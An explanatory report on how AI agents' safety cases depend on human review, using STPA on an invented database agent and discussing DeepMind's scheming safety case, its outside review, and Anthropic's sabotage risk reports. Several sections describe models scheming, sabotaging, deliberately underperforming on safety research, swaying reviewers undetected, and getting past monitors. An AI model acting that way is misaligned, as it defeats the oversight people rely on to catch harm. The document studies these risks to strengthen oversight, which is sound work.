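Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from her theory of why accidents happen. Traditional methods mostly look for chains of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank until it bursts. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while its controls keep it within certain limits. It can exceed those limits when a part breaks, or even when every part works as its designers intended.

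Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from the car ferries of Washington state in their handbook for the method. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until it could find enough tow trucks, even though nothing had broken.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is closer to the database company's problem, because the plant also seems to have depended on human review. Operators restarting a reactor added heat when it was already too hot. They had no training in start-up, their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the alarms were normal. According to Leveson, managers seemed to rely on "operators seeing something strange and stopping the process", without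 giving them the information or training to do it.

STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Model the control structure, meaning who or what controls what.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how those actions could happen or how a safe action could have no effect.

The example below starts from the database company's original arrangements, before any of the fixes in earlier sections.

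### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. The company might write:

- **L-1:** Permanent loss of customer data.
- **L-2:** Customer records go out of date because the agent's work has stalled.
- **H-1:** The live database lacks customer data that it should hold. [L-1]
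- **H-2:** Necessary changes do not reach the live database. [L-2]

The company may be able to recover from H-1 with a backup, but in the worst case last night's backup failed and the loss is permanent. L-2 is on the list because an engineer could prevent L-1 by rejecting everything.

"The engineer approves a bad command" does not belong in the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual components or causes when identifying hazards, because analysts who do so may overlook other causes later.

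Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "The live database must hold all the customer data that it should." Another form of constraint covers what to do if the hazard occurs anyway. In this example, the company must notice the missing data and restore it while a good backup exists.

### Drawing the engineer into the diagram

In a control structure diagram, controllers are above the things they control. Downward arrows represent control actions, such as commands and approvals, and upward arrows represent feedback. Each controller has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

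The company's diagram has management at the top, then the engineer, the agent and the database. In words, its arrows are:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions (down) | Feedback (up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Engineer | Assign the review work, set the procedure and targets | Weekly number of approvals, incident reports |
| Management | Agent | Set permissions, choose the model | Number of jobs completed |
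| Engineer | Agent | Approve or reject a live change, grant or withdraw a standing approval | The agent's summary of the change |
| Agent | Database | Read, alter and delete data | Query results, error messages |

The company's original safety case would supply only the bottom row of the diagram, so an analyst who stopped there would show an agent that can delete live data with nobody above it. Somebody at the company would probably object that an engineer approves those deletions, and the analyst would then add the engineer.

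To fill in the last column, the analyst must also find out what the engineer sees on screen, which in this case is only the agent's summary. No arrow runs from the database to the engineer, so all of the engineer's information about the agent's work comes from the agent. Leveson and Thomas say that simply drawing the diagram can make such flaws "painfully obvious", and one of their examples is a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe action.

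They also describe a way to work out what feedback is missing. The analyst starts from a controller's responsibility, then asks what the controller must know to fulfil it and where that knowledge could come from. The engineer is responsible for rejecting changes that would remove data the company needs. To do this, the engineer must know which rows the command matches, which rows the job was supposed to affect, and whether a recent backup contains them. The database can supply the matching rows, the person who requested the job can explain its purpose, and the backup system can report its last good copy. None of these is in the table, so the company should add all three.

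Similarly, managers cannot tell from a weekly count of approvals whether anyone read the requests, so they could keep believing the review works long after it has stopped working.

An arrow means only that a way of sending a command or feedback exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew does not mean that the radio works or that the crew will follow instructions. Similarly, a box labelled "Engineer" does not mean that the engineer is at their desk. In the next two steps, the analyst looks at what could go wrong.

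### Four ways the engineer's control can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. There are four types:

- The controller does not provide an action that safety requires.
- The controller provides an action that causes a hazard.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

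Leveson and Thomas say that these types are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action fits one of them. Analysts can still fail to think of the context that makes an action unsafe.

Analysts must list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. "The agent deletes rows outside its assigned job" therefore stays on the list even though an engineer reviews the agent's changes. By contrast, in its assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an unwanted MCAS movement a lower hazard grade because it assumed pilots would respond in time.

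The context must also describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. An analyst would therefore write "The engineer approves a change whose filter matches customers who are not duplicates" rather than "The engineer approves a change that they wrongly think is harmless". The engineer's mistaken belief belongs in the loss scenario, which explains why they approved the change. The scenarios below are all invented.

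**The engineer does not reject a harmful change.** Not answering is dangerous only if a change can run without an answer. The company classed the agent's nightly clean-up as harmless because it emptied only temporary tables. Later, a developer started storing customers' delivery addresses in one of those tables, and the agent emptied it that night. The engineer received no review request, so they believed no live change was taking place. The company had assumed that *its list of actions needing review was still correct*.

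**The engineer approves a harmful change.** The agent asks to remove 4,000 duplicate customers, but its filter treats any two people with the same surname and postcode as one person. Suppose the company has already added the database's own count of matching rows, which is also 4,000. The engineer remembers that a faulty import last week created thousands of duplicates, so 4,000 seems plausible. The feedback is accurate, but the engineer draws the wrong conclusion from it. The assumption is that *the engineer can tell which rows a command should affect*. A sample of the matching rows would help more than the count.

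Several feedback signals can also support the same false belief. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (Leveson, 2013) describes an overflow accident at Whiting in which an operator did not know that a tank was filling. The operator had closed the intake valve, the control board showed it as closed, and the flow meter showed no flow. The alarm for a high level was out of order, so it did not sound.

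**The engineer rejects a change after it has run.** The approval tool lets a change run if nobody answers the request within ten minutes. The engineer suspects a command and asks the billing team about it, as the procedure requires. The team replies after twelve minutes, and the engineer clicks "reject". The page has not refreshed and still shows the change as pending, so the engineer believes they have stopped it. The assumption is that *a change waits until somebody answers*. The engineer was attentive, suspected the right command and followed the procedure, but the procedure caused the delay.

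**A standing approval lasts too long.** Only a standing approval can last too long, because an ordinary approval happens at one moment. In January, the engineer lets the agent delete rows from an old orders table without asking, because another system has copies. In March, the sales team starts using the table to record returned orders, which are stored nowhere else. The agent keeps deleting rows without sending a request to the engineer, who still believes that every row has a copy. The assumption is that *somebody withdraws a standing approval when the reason for it no longer holds*. This assumption is especially likely to fail unnoticed, because a standing approval removes the feedback that would show that the approval is out of date.

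STPA also covers cases where the controller acts correctly but the action has no effect. For example, the engineer rejects a change in time, but a scheduler has already copied the command to a second server, which runs it. The company had assumed that a rejection reaches every place where the change could run.

The same analysis should cover managers. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent technical authority, including an official who approved exceptions to technical requirements. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) lists ways this official could fail, such as approving an unsafe exception, letting exceptions become routine, or taking so long that engineers start working around the official. Leveson says all of these had contributed to the loss of Columbia. At the database company, slow reviews could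 likewise lead a manager to demand broad standing approvals, so a delay that first looks like a nuisance under L-2 could help to cause L-1.

### Checking assumptions after the analysis

The assumptions behind a safety design can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The database engineer may never have been able to tell which rows a command should affect. The list of actions needing review, however, was correct until a developer changed a table. At Moerdijk, tests had shown that the original catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests.

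Leveson proposes monitoring such assumptions with leading indicators, warning signs that an assumption is false or weakening. For each indicator, the organisation records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. She recommends planning the response in advance because people tend to explain away bad news. In some cases, she also recommends having someone outside the project do the checking.

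Her account of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what can happen otherwise. The aircraft carried TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The system's safety depended on the assumptions that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS if a controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to do so. The staffing assumption had been false at night for some time. The airline had long failed to provide the training, and apparently nobody was making sure that it did. Nobody had ever checked whether pilots obeyed TCAS in such conflicts.

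Some of Leveson's terms come from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly to help US Army clients with medium- and long-term defence planning. She cites James Dewar's 2002 book on the method. The database company could use three of its ideas:

- **A shaping action helps to keep an assumption true.** The approval tool could make every standing approval expire after seven days unless the engineer renews it.
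- **A hedging action prepares for an assumption to fail.** The company could keep daily backups that the agent cannot alter, and practise restoring them.
- **A signpost is a foreseeable change that triggers a planned response.** When the company replaces the agent's model, it could cancel all standing approvals until its engineers have practised on the new model's commands.

Signposts cover only changes that somebody foresaw, so the company also needs regular checks:

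| Assumption | Check | When | Response if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of actions needing review is correct | Compare the tables the agent changed with the list | Every night | Require approval for every action that changes data |
| The engineer can tell which rows a command should affect | Include known harmful commands among requests on a copy of the database | Every three months | Pause deletions and improve the screen |
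| A change waits until somebody answers | Leave a harmless test request unanswered for a day | After each update to the approval tool | Stop live changes until the tool is fixed |
| Somebody withdraws outdated standing approvals | Ask the people who use each table whether the reason still holds | Every three days | Withdraw the approval and restore any lost data |

If the company keeps backups for a week, a monthly check of standing approvals could reveal a deletion three weeks too late. The interval in the last row has to be short enough to leave time to restore the data before the backup expires.

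A long list of assumptions could become unmanageable. When Leveson and others analysed NASA's new technical authority, they found 250 potential risks, but most did not need continual monitoring because shaping or hedging actions could deal with them. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA had been collecting 600 measurements a month, none of which had helped to predict the accident. Leveson also reports an experiment at a drinking water plant, where researchers used an extension of STPA to find 43 warning signs. Staff were already using six of them, and the plant added 14 to its safety management system.

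### Turning a finding into a node in the argument

Reversing an unsafe control action gives a controller constraint, just as reversing a hazard gives a system constraint. In the standing approval example, the constraint would be "The engineer must not leave a standing approval in force after the reason for it has ended." This is a requirement, so it cannot be true or false. To use it as a GSN goal, the company would have to restate it as a claim, such as "No standing approval stays in force after the reason for it has ended."

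The company can then use the loss scenario to find supporting goals. One might be that standing approvals expire after seven days, with a test of the approval tool as evidence. But a sales team could start using the table on the second day, so another goal should be that the company learns of such changes before the agent deletes anything. If the company has no evidence for that goal, it should leave the goal undeveloped or stop granting standing approvals for deletions.

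Under the earlier rule for choosing between assumptions and goals, "The engineer can tell which rows a command should affect" should also be a goal, but "The database and the approval tool have accurate clocks" can remain an assumption.

The TCAS specification that Leveson helped to write puts assumptions beneath the requirements that depend on them. One requirement is that pilots can switch off the instructions to climb or descend, and the assumption beneath it is that they will do so only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. A standing approval also switches off a protection that would be a nuisance in some circumstances. The company could attach a comparable assumption to its own goal and include the label of the unsafe control action in the node. If a check later showed that the assumption was false, staff could quickly find the claims that depended on it.

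Analysts can also start from an existing safety case and use STPA to look for omissions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) took a similar approach with a published sketch of a safety case for an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. Its purpose was to show how a company could use STPA to inform a safety case or check its coverage.

### Studies of language-model agents

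*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which the paper reconstructs from public documents. The control structure has three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful.

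They give two explanations. In one, the team correctly sees that it should stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning sits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the team. One of their sources, OpenAI's description of its internal monitoring, gives a review delay of 30 minutes. If the database agent spread its 400 daily actions evenly, it would take about eight of them in that time.

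Carlucci and colleagues used a related method for analysing early plans and found gaps in who has authority. In the companies' public documents, they found a named role that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could reduce it. The documents also mentioned the authority to pause or restrict a system without naming who held it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such people may exist inside the companies, but an outsider could not confirm it.

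*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools. Its example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting to make room for a user's medical appointment, then reveals the nature of the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. The paper turns the hazards into rules that separate software enforces. The software blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and asks the user to confirm ambiguous or high-stakes ones. The design limits confirmations because people who receive too many get used to them and stop paying attention.

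Doshi and colleagues also built a formal model of their design and showed that, within the limits they checked, private data could not leak once the rules applied. But in the model, a user's confirmation is one of the steps that can make it acceptable to send private data, and clicking "yes" without reading counts the same as confirming after careful thought. The guarantee therefore still assumes human review in the cases that the rules leave to the user.

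*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) analyses an AI tool for safety analysis. It counts the on-call engineer as a controller, along with the language model and the software that checks the model's output.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model, so neither group observed a real reviewer. Their work shows that analysts can use STPA to identify specific questions about reviewers of AI agents, but not how often those reviewers fail.

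### Dependence on the diagram, and no measure of likelihood

If an analyst leaves a controller out of the diagram, the analysis will not cover it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts using the same sources would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards, but they say the method is meant to make such judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. This is a reasonable reply if somebody who knows the work inspects the diagram. The database company should show it to the engineer, who would notice a missing arrow much sooner than an outside consultant.

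Small mistakes may not matter much. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will usually find the same problem in the next step, when looking for missing or late feedback. Leaving out a person is more serious, because later steps may not reveal the omission.

People are also harder to model than machines. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, warns that it may be difficult to represent precisely how front-line workers adapt to changing conditions. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, wrote that STPA could benefit from more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and extended its analysis of controllers to provide some. Carlucci and colleagues found one important weakness of human review with a different method, used to study how ordinary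 variation in people's work can add up to an accident. They argue that even a careful reviewer will tend to confirm an agent's explanation if they read it before or alongside the agent's code. An STPA analyst could describe this as a flawed process model, but would have to think of the problem first.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which could deter a company with one database agent and a few engineers.

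Leveson deliberately leaves out probabilities, arguing that estimates of likelihood are often badly wrong for new technology and human behaviour. Boeing estimated that one type of battery problem on the 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. She would instead ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. If it could, the organisation should protect against the failure in some way, though not necessarily an expensive one.

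This is a good reason not to dismiss a scenario early, but it gives the company little help in deciding what to fix first. Leveson suggests ranking indicators by the severity of the hazards they relate to, but all four of the engineer's unsafe control actions lead to H-1, so severity alone would not rank them. ICAO notes that some people see the lack of a built-in way to quantify risk as a hindrance. Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking of their findings to companies that have records of incidents and reviews.

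The database company could combine STPA with the three quantities from earlier. An outdated list of actions and an outdated standing approval both reduce coverage, because harmful changes never reach the engineer. Approving a harmful change is a failure of recognition. Late rejections, and rejections that do not reach the second server, reduce effective stop. In the earlier invented figures, the engineer had wrongly approved most of the harmful changes that got through, so the company should start with what the engineer sees on the approval screen.

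## The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

In a 2025 paper, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own). Six outside assessors examined the argument and published their findings in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that the argument relied on a claim about human oversight for which DeepMind had given almost no evidence.

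### DeepMind's argument, premise by premise

As the assessors describe it, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

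Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to know facts about itself and its surroundings, use them to achieve something, and seek out more. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, because a model that lacks either of the two abilities it needs cannot succeed.

DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and argued that the model's poor results showed it lacked both abilities. The assessors thought the results were informative about those tasks but only weak evidence about a deployed model. For example, nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file.

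The first premise, that severe harm would take exceptional stealth, relies on human review. To support it, DeepMind claimed that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It reasoned that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. A model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those few people to cause severe harm.

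The claim about people therefore determines how high the model can safely score on its tests. Suppose the most skilled humans score 90 out of 100 on a stealth test and the model scores 40 (invented figures). If oversight stops everyone who scores below 90, the model is far from dangerous. But if someone who scores 30 could get past oversight and cause severe harm, the same model is already dangerous. No test of the model can show which case holds, because that depends on how good the oversight is.

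The database company could similarly argue that an employee would need great skill at concealment to wipe customer data, because a colleague reviews every live change, and that the agent has no such skill. Even if tests showed that the agent lacks the skill, the company would still need evidence that the colleague reads the changes.

DeepMind's top claim relies even more on oversight because it covers severe harm of any kind, not only harm from scheming. The assessors took this wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case, the people overseeing the model also have to catch mistakes it makes when it isn't scheming.

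### How the assessors worked

The assessors each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, the method of challenging a positive argument with defeaters. One of its creators, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote the review, so the review is not an independent test of the method.

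The assessors first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then spent six weeks on a structured analysis, in which they checked the definitions and the logic, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm and weighed the test results. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the harm will happen.

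Many of the final criticisms had already appeared in at least one assessor's notes from the first reading, and it was clear by then that the safety case was incomplete. Assessors with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of the problems. The structured stage mostly made these doubts more precise and better supported.

The assessors checked the evidence for the claim about default oversight. DeepMind's diagram labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but they found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies in the paper. The closest thing was a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, which they called "an intuitive analogy".

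They also drew a model of the deployed system with eleven components, including the tools, the memory, the safety monitors and the language model, which was the only component DeepMind had tested. Two of the others are people: a developer who sets the tasks and a reviewer who approves the results. Like the control diagram in STPA, this makes the reviewer hard to overlook.

Their analysis of how harm could arise included scenarios that begin with an employee's mistake. In one, a coding agent changes the settings of a live service, and a reviewer approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. An ordinary change in demand then causes a failure that affects payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs coding ability but not stealth or situational awareness, so DeepMind's tests could be entirely accurate without ruling out this scenario.

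At the end of the project, the assessors checked their original notes for points they had failed to develop and found four significant ones, two of them about oversight. One was that a model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. The other was that DeepMind presented its case as an argument about what the model is unable to do, although its discussion of oversight suggested an argument about how well people can control it. This confusion probably makes the premise about people easier to miss, because a reader who expects an argument about a model's abilities has little reason to look for a claim about staff.

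### What the oversight claim takes for granted

The assessors identified at least three premises beneath the claim about default oversight:

- Ordinary oversight has historically been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees.
- AI agents resemble employees in the respects that matter to oversight.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind established none of the premises. One of the three counter-cases is entirely about oversight. It gives five grounds for doubt, three of which each challenge one of the premises.

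**The assessors cite three past failures of oversight.** In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with the necessary access made a change that the ordinary controls did not stop. In the third case, the bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after one of its traders concealed unauthorised trades.

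**Companies have reasons to oversee agents less closely.** Review takes time, and an agent is most useful when it does not have to wait. Agents can also produce more work than a company has people to check. As an agent builds a good record, people tend to trust it more and examine its work less. The database company could check for this by timing its reviews. If engineers spend five minutes on a colleague's change and 20 seconds on a similar one from the agent (invented figures), the second premise is false at that company, even though the same approval rule applies to both.

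AI agents can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, and they may have specialised abilities that a reviewer cannot follow. Copies of a model also share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so they may all make the same mistake. A company with 100 employees has some protection against this because they think differently from one another, but it has much less with 100 copies of one model.

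DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, who can approve or stop an action, how quickly they can intervene or how they would report a problem. It also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these details, nobody can check whether the model is under the same oversight as an employee.

**Human reviewers have known weaknesses.** They may trust automated systems too readily, tire of alerts, work under time pressure or misunderstand what an agent can do. A model's output may also mislead them. The assessors cite one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

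That figure is not the share of harmful actions a reviewer would miss, because influencing someone's decision is different from getting a dangerous command past an engineer whose job is to look for one. The assessors considered the test a poor measure of stealth, since the result might instead reflect persuasion, weak oversight or time pressure. But all three could also be present when the database engineer reviews a command, so the result is more relevant to the human-review premise than to the claim it was meant to test. It gives DeepMind a good reason to measure how well its reviewers recognise harm.

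Another concern in the counter-case is that oversight may become less independent over time. If AI systems help to write the monitoring software, the evaluations and the logs, people will rely on AI to find out whether AI is behaving well. For example, if the database company lets the agent maintain the approval screen, a single misunderstanding of the customer tables could cause both a harmful command and a misleading description of it. The engineer would still review every change, but the review would no longer be an independent check.

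### Objections to the review

The assessors list 20 defeaters and mark ten of them as doubts DeepMind had already raised itself. Six of the 20 concern the claim that oversight makes exceptional stealth necessary. DeepMind had noted five of those, including that models may act too fast for people and that commercial pressure may weaken oversight. The assessors added the sixth, that DeepMind gave no evidence for its assumption that oversight would work.

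DeepMind therefore deserves credit for its openness, and the assessors were not the first to point out that AI agents differ from employees. But DeepMind listed its doubts without resolving them. It maintained that its safety case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim about oversight was still unsupported. The defeater that the assessors added is the most important of the six, because evidence about real oversight would help to settle the other five.

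The paper may also never have been meant to justify a deployment. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document summarising the model and its tests, cites the safety case, but a later version of DeepMind's safety policy calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The assessors could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions.

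If DeepMind's paper was research, it seems unfair to criticise it for lacking a hazard log and numerical risk targets. The assessors acknowledge that such gaps are common across the field and praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly. But it is fair to expect even a research paper to include the threat modelling and examples it names as its evidence. DeepMind could also have avoided the ambiguity by stating the paper's purpose. Anthropic (2025) did so in a pilot report on similar risks, which it described as "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy.

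Two of the three historical examples are weaker than the assessors suggest. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. The CrowdStrike outage contradicts the literal wording of DeepMind's claim, which makes no exception for accidents, but DeepMind could easily reword the claim to cover only deliberate harm.

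The accidents would still be relevant to the reworded claim. If a company's controls let through an unintended harmful change, they might also let through the same change made deliberately. But large companies make many changes, and an accident may be the rare one that every control missed. A few such cases are enough to cast doubt on "cannot cause severe harm", but they provide little evidence of how often oversight fails.

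Another problem with the Knight Capital example is that the loss was too small to meet the assessors' own definition of severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term precisely, so the assessors set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than half of that amount. The CrowdStrike outage probably meets the threshold. The assessors put its cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the headline of the article they cite gives £2.3 billion as an upper estimate.

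Société Générale is the strongest example, because the loss was well above the threshold and the trader hid his trades deliberately. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the few people skilled enough to get past oversight. The assessors say the case did not involve concealment at that level, but they give no details to support this. Even without any examples, DeepMind was responsible for supporting its claim and did not do so.

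DeepMind could fix much of this without changing the model. The assessors recommend gathering evidence from realistic tests of how reviewers and monitors perform against an adversary. They also suggest limiting the claim to an environment with specified oversight, so that the safety case would not apply to a team that used the model without that oversight.

### How Anthropic states its reliance on people

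The AI company Anthropic is more explicit about its reliance on human review in the *Sabotage Risk Report* it wrote about its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sabotage here means a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic requires a person to review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. It also considers whether the model might deliberately do poor work on safety research. It notes that people often take part in this research and review it, but rates this as only a weak protection and expects it to weaken as AI does more of the work.

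The report includes a table of claims that the argument depends on, with examples of what would undermine each one. One claim is that no critical safety or security research is automated without some participation by people who understand the situation. That claim would be in doubt if no human experts routinely reviewed the work in the depth needed to spot serious problems often enough. Like ONR's Operator Schedule, the table helps staff see when a planned change would weaken the argument.

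Anthropic also admits that human review of commands from its coding agent, Claude Code, appears weak, probably because users almost never see a malicious command and so become less cautious. Claude Code usually asks users to approve commands that they have not already allowed, but most users let it make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

At Anthropic, an AI supervisor checks at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. Another model removes common false alarms, and a third step summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one for every 500 flags. Claude models do the flagging, filtering and summarising, so the process has some of the circularity that the DeepMind assessors warned about. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial cases in one test, but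 Anthropic had not tested the whole process from end to end.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had much better access to Anthropic than the DeepMind assessors had to DeepMind. It read an unredacted version of the report and asked about more than two dozen points. However, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's findings, which made METR less independent than the DeepMind assessors.

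METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record shares some of the weakness of the database company's year without data loss, because people may have been catching the model's mistakes.

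METR also found a premise missing from Anthropic's table. The argument depended partly on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Such a developer could give the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Anthropic included the assumption in its 2025 report but left it out in 2026. METR recommended putting it back, testing the company's code review and other checks against an adversary, and extending the AI supervisor's coverage from 10% to nearly 100%.

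METR had looked for such premises more directly when reviewing the earlier report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that, near the start of the process, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to be important and asked the company to confirm them. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

People have had a growing amount of AI-written work to review. By the time of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Claude was writing a large majority of the code entering the company's production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Long-Term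 Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

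## How well these techniques find hidden premises

The outside assessors of Google DeepMind's safety case noted many of their final criticisms on first reading, before they began any structured analysis, so it is hard to tell how much the structured method contributed. A good test would give two groups of assessors a safety argument with several known hidden premises and have only one group use the technique. Most of the published evidence is weaker, and consists largely of people's accounts of their own work and small studies without a comparison group.

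### Two readers of the same argument

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for fallacies in three industrial safety arguments. Two members of the team read each argument separately, then compared notes and agreed on which criticisms were valid. The overlap in this table follows from their totals:

| Argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
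|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically (nine pages of GSN) | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay (22 pages of prose) | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system (two pages of GSN) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The overlap in the first row is probably misleading, because reviewer A flagged one faulty inference only the first few times it appeared, while reviewer B flagged it every time.

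The type of fallacy closest to a hidden premise is "omission of key evidence". The two reviewers found five of these, each noticed by only one of them at first. Both accepted all five after comparing notes, so an omission may be much easier to recognise when someone else points it out than to find alone.

Both reviewers did notice one important gap in the airspace argument. The claim that the whole airspace was safe rested on the safety of each region, and the argument left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Reviewers can therefore sometimes notice a missing premise about people working together.

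The study gives little evidence about whether GSN helps, because nobody compared a GSN version and a prose version of the same argument. The reviewers found the prose argument the most convincing of the three. The diagrams did make some errors easy to point out. For example, four premises in one diagram supported a claim that there was enough evidence that the flight crew training design was valid, but three of them were only claims that somebody had specified parts of the training.

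Software is unlikely to find the hidden premises that these techniques miss. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), tools for checking assurance cases mostly cover structure, such as whether claims lead to evidence, and offer limited help with content.

### Accounts from people who listed doubts

*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how BlackBerry QNX applied eliminative argumentation to an operating system whose safety case had already satisfied auditors six times. For the 2018 certification, the company found more than twenty problems it had previously missed. It could fix some immediately. For others, it sent the certification body thirteen requests, each with a plan for fixing a problem over time.

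One of the problems concerned human review. Programmers who submitted a code change for review had to publish the results of an automatic check with it. When the company asked in earlier years whether programmers followed this rule, they said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews found the same. In 2018 the company instead asked whether anyone could recall a time when the rule was *not* followed. Some programmers then explained that when a reviewer asked for corrections, the corrected version did not always come with new results. This had bothered them for some time but had seemed too minor to report.

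The hidden premise was that reviewers had up-to-date results for the code they approved, which was true of the first version of a change but not always of the last. The database company could borrow the question by asking, "Can you remember approving a change you hadn't fully read?" This invites reviewers to give an example instead of just answering yes, as they might to "Do you review every change?"

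This is one company's account of its own product, and no second team looked for problems in another way. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes. The reworded question may explain some of the results, and anyone can use it without adopting the rest of the method.

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how four engineers used eliminative argumentation to write an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. Writing it took about 92 working days, and the finished case had 506 nodes, including 105 defeaters. Ten of the defeaters described risks that the public documentation did not detail, and experts at CERN confirmed that all ten were relevant.

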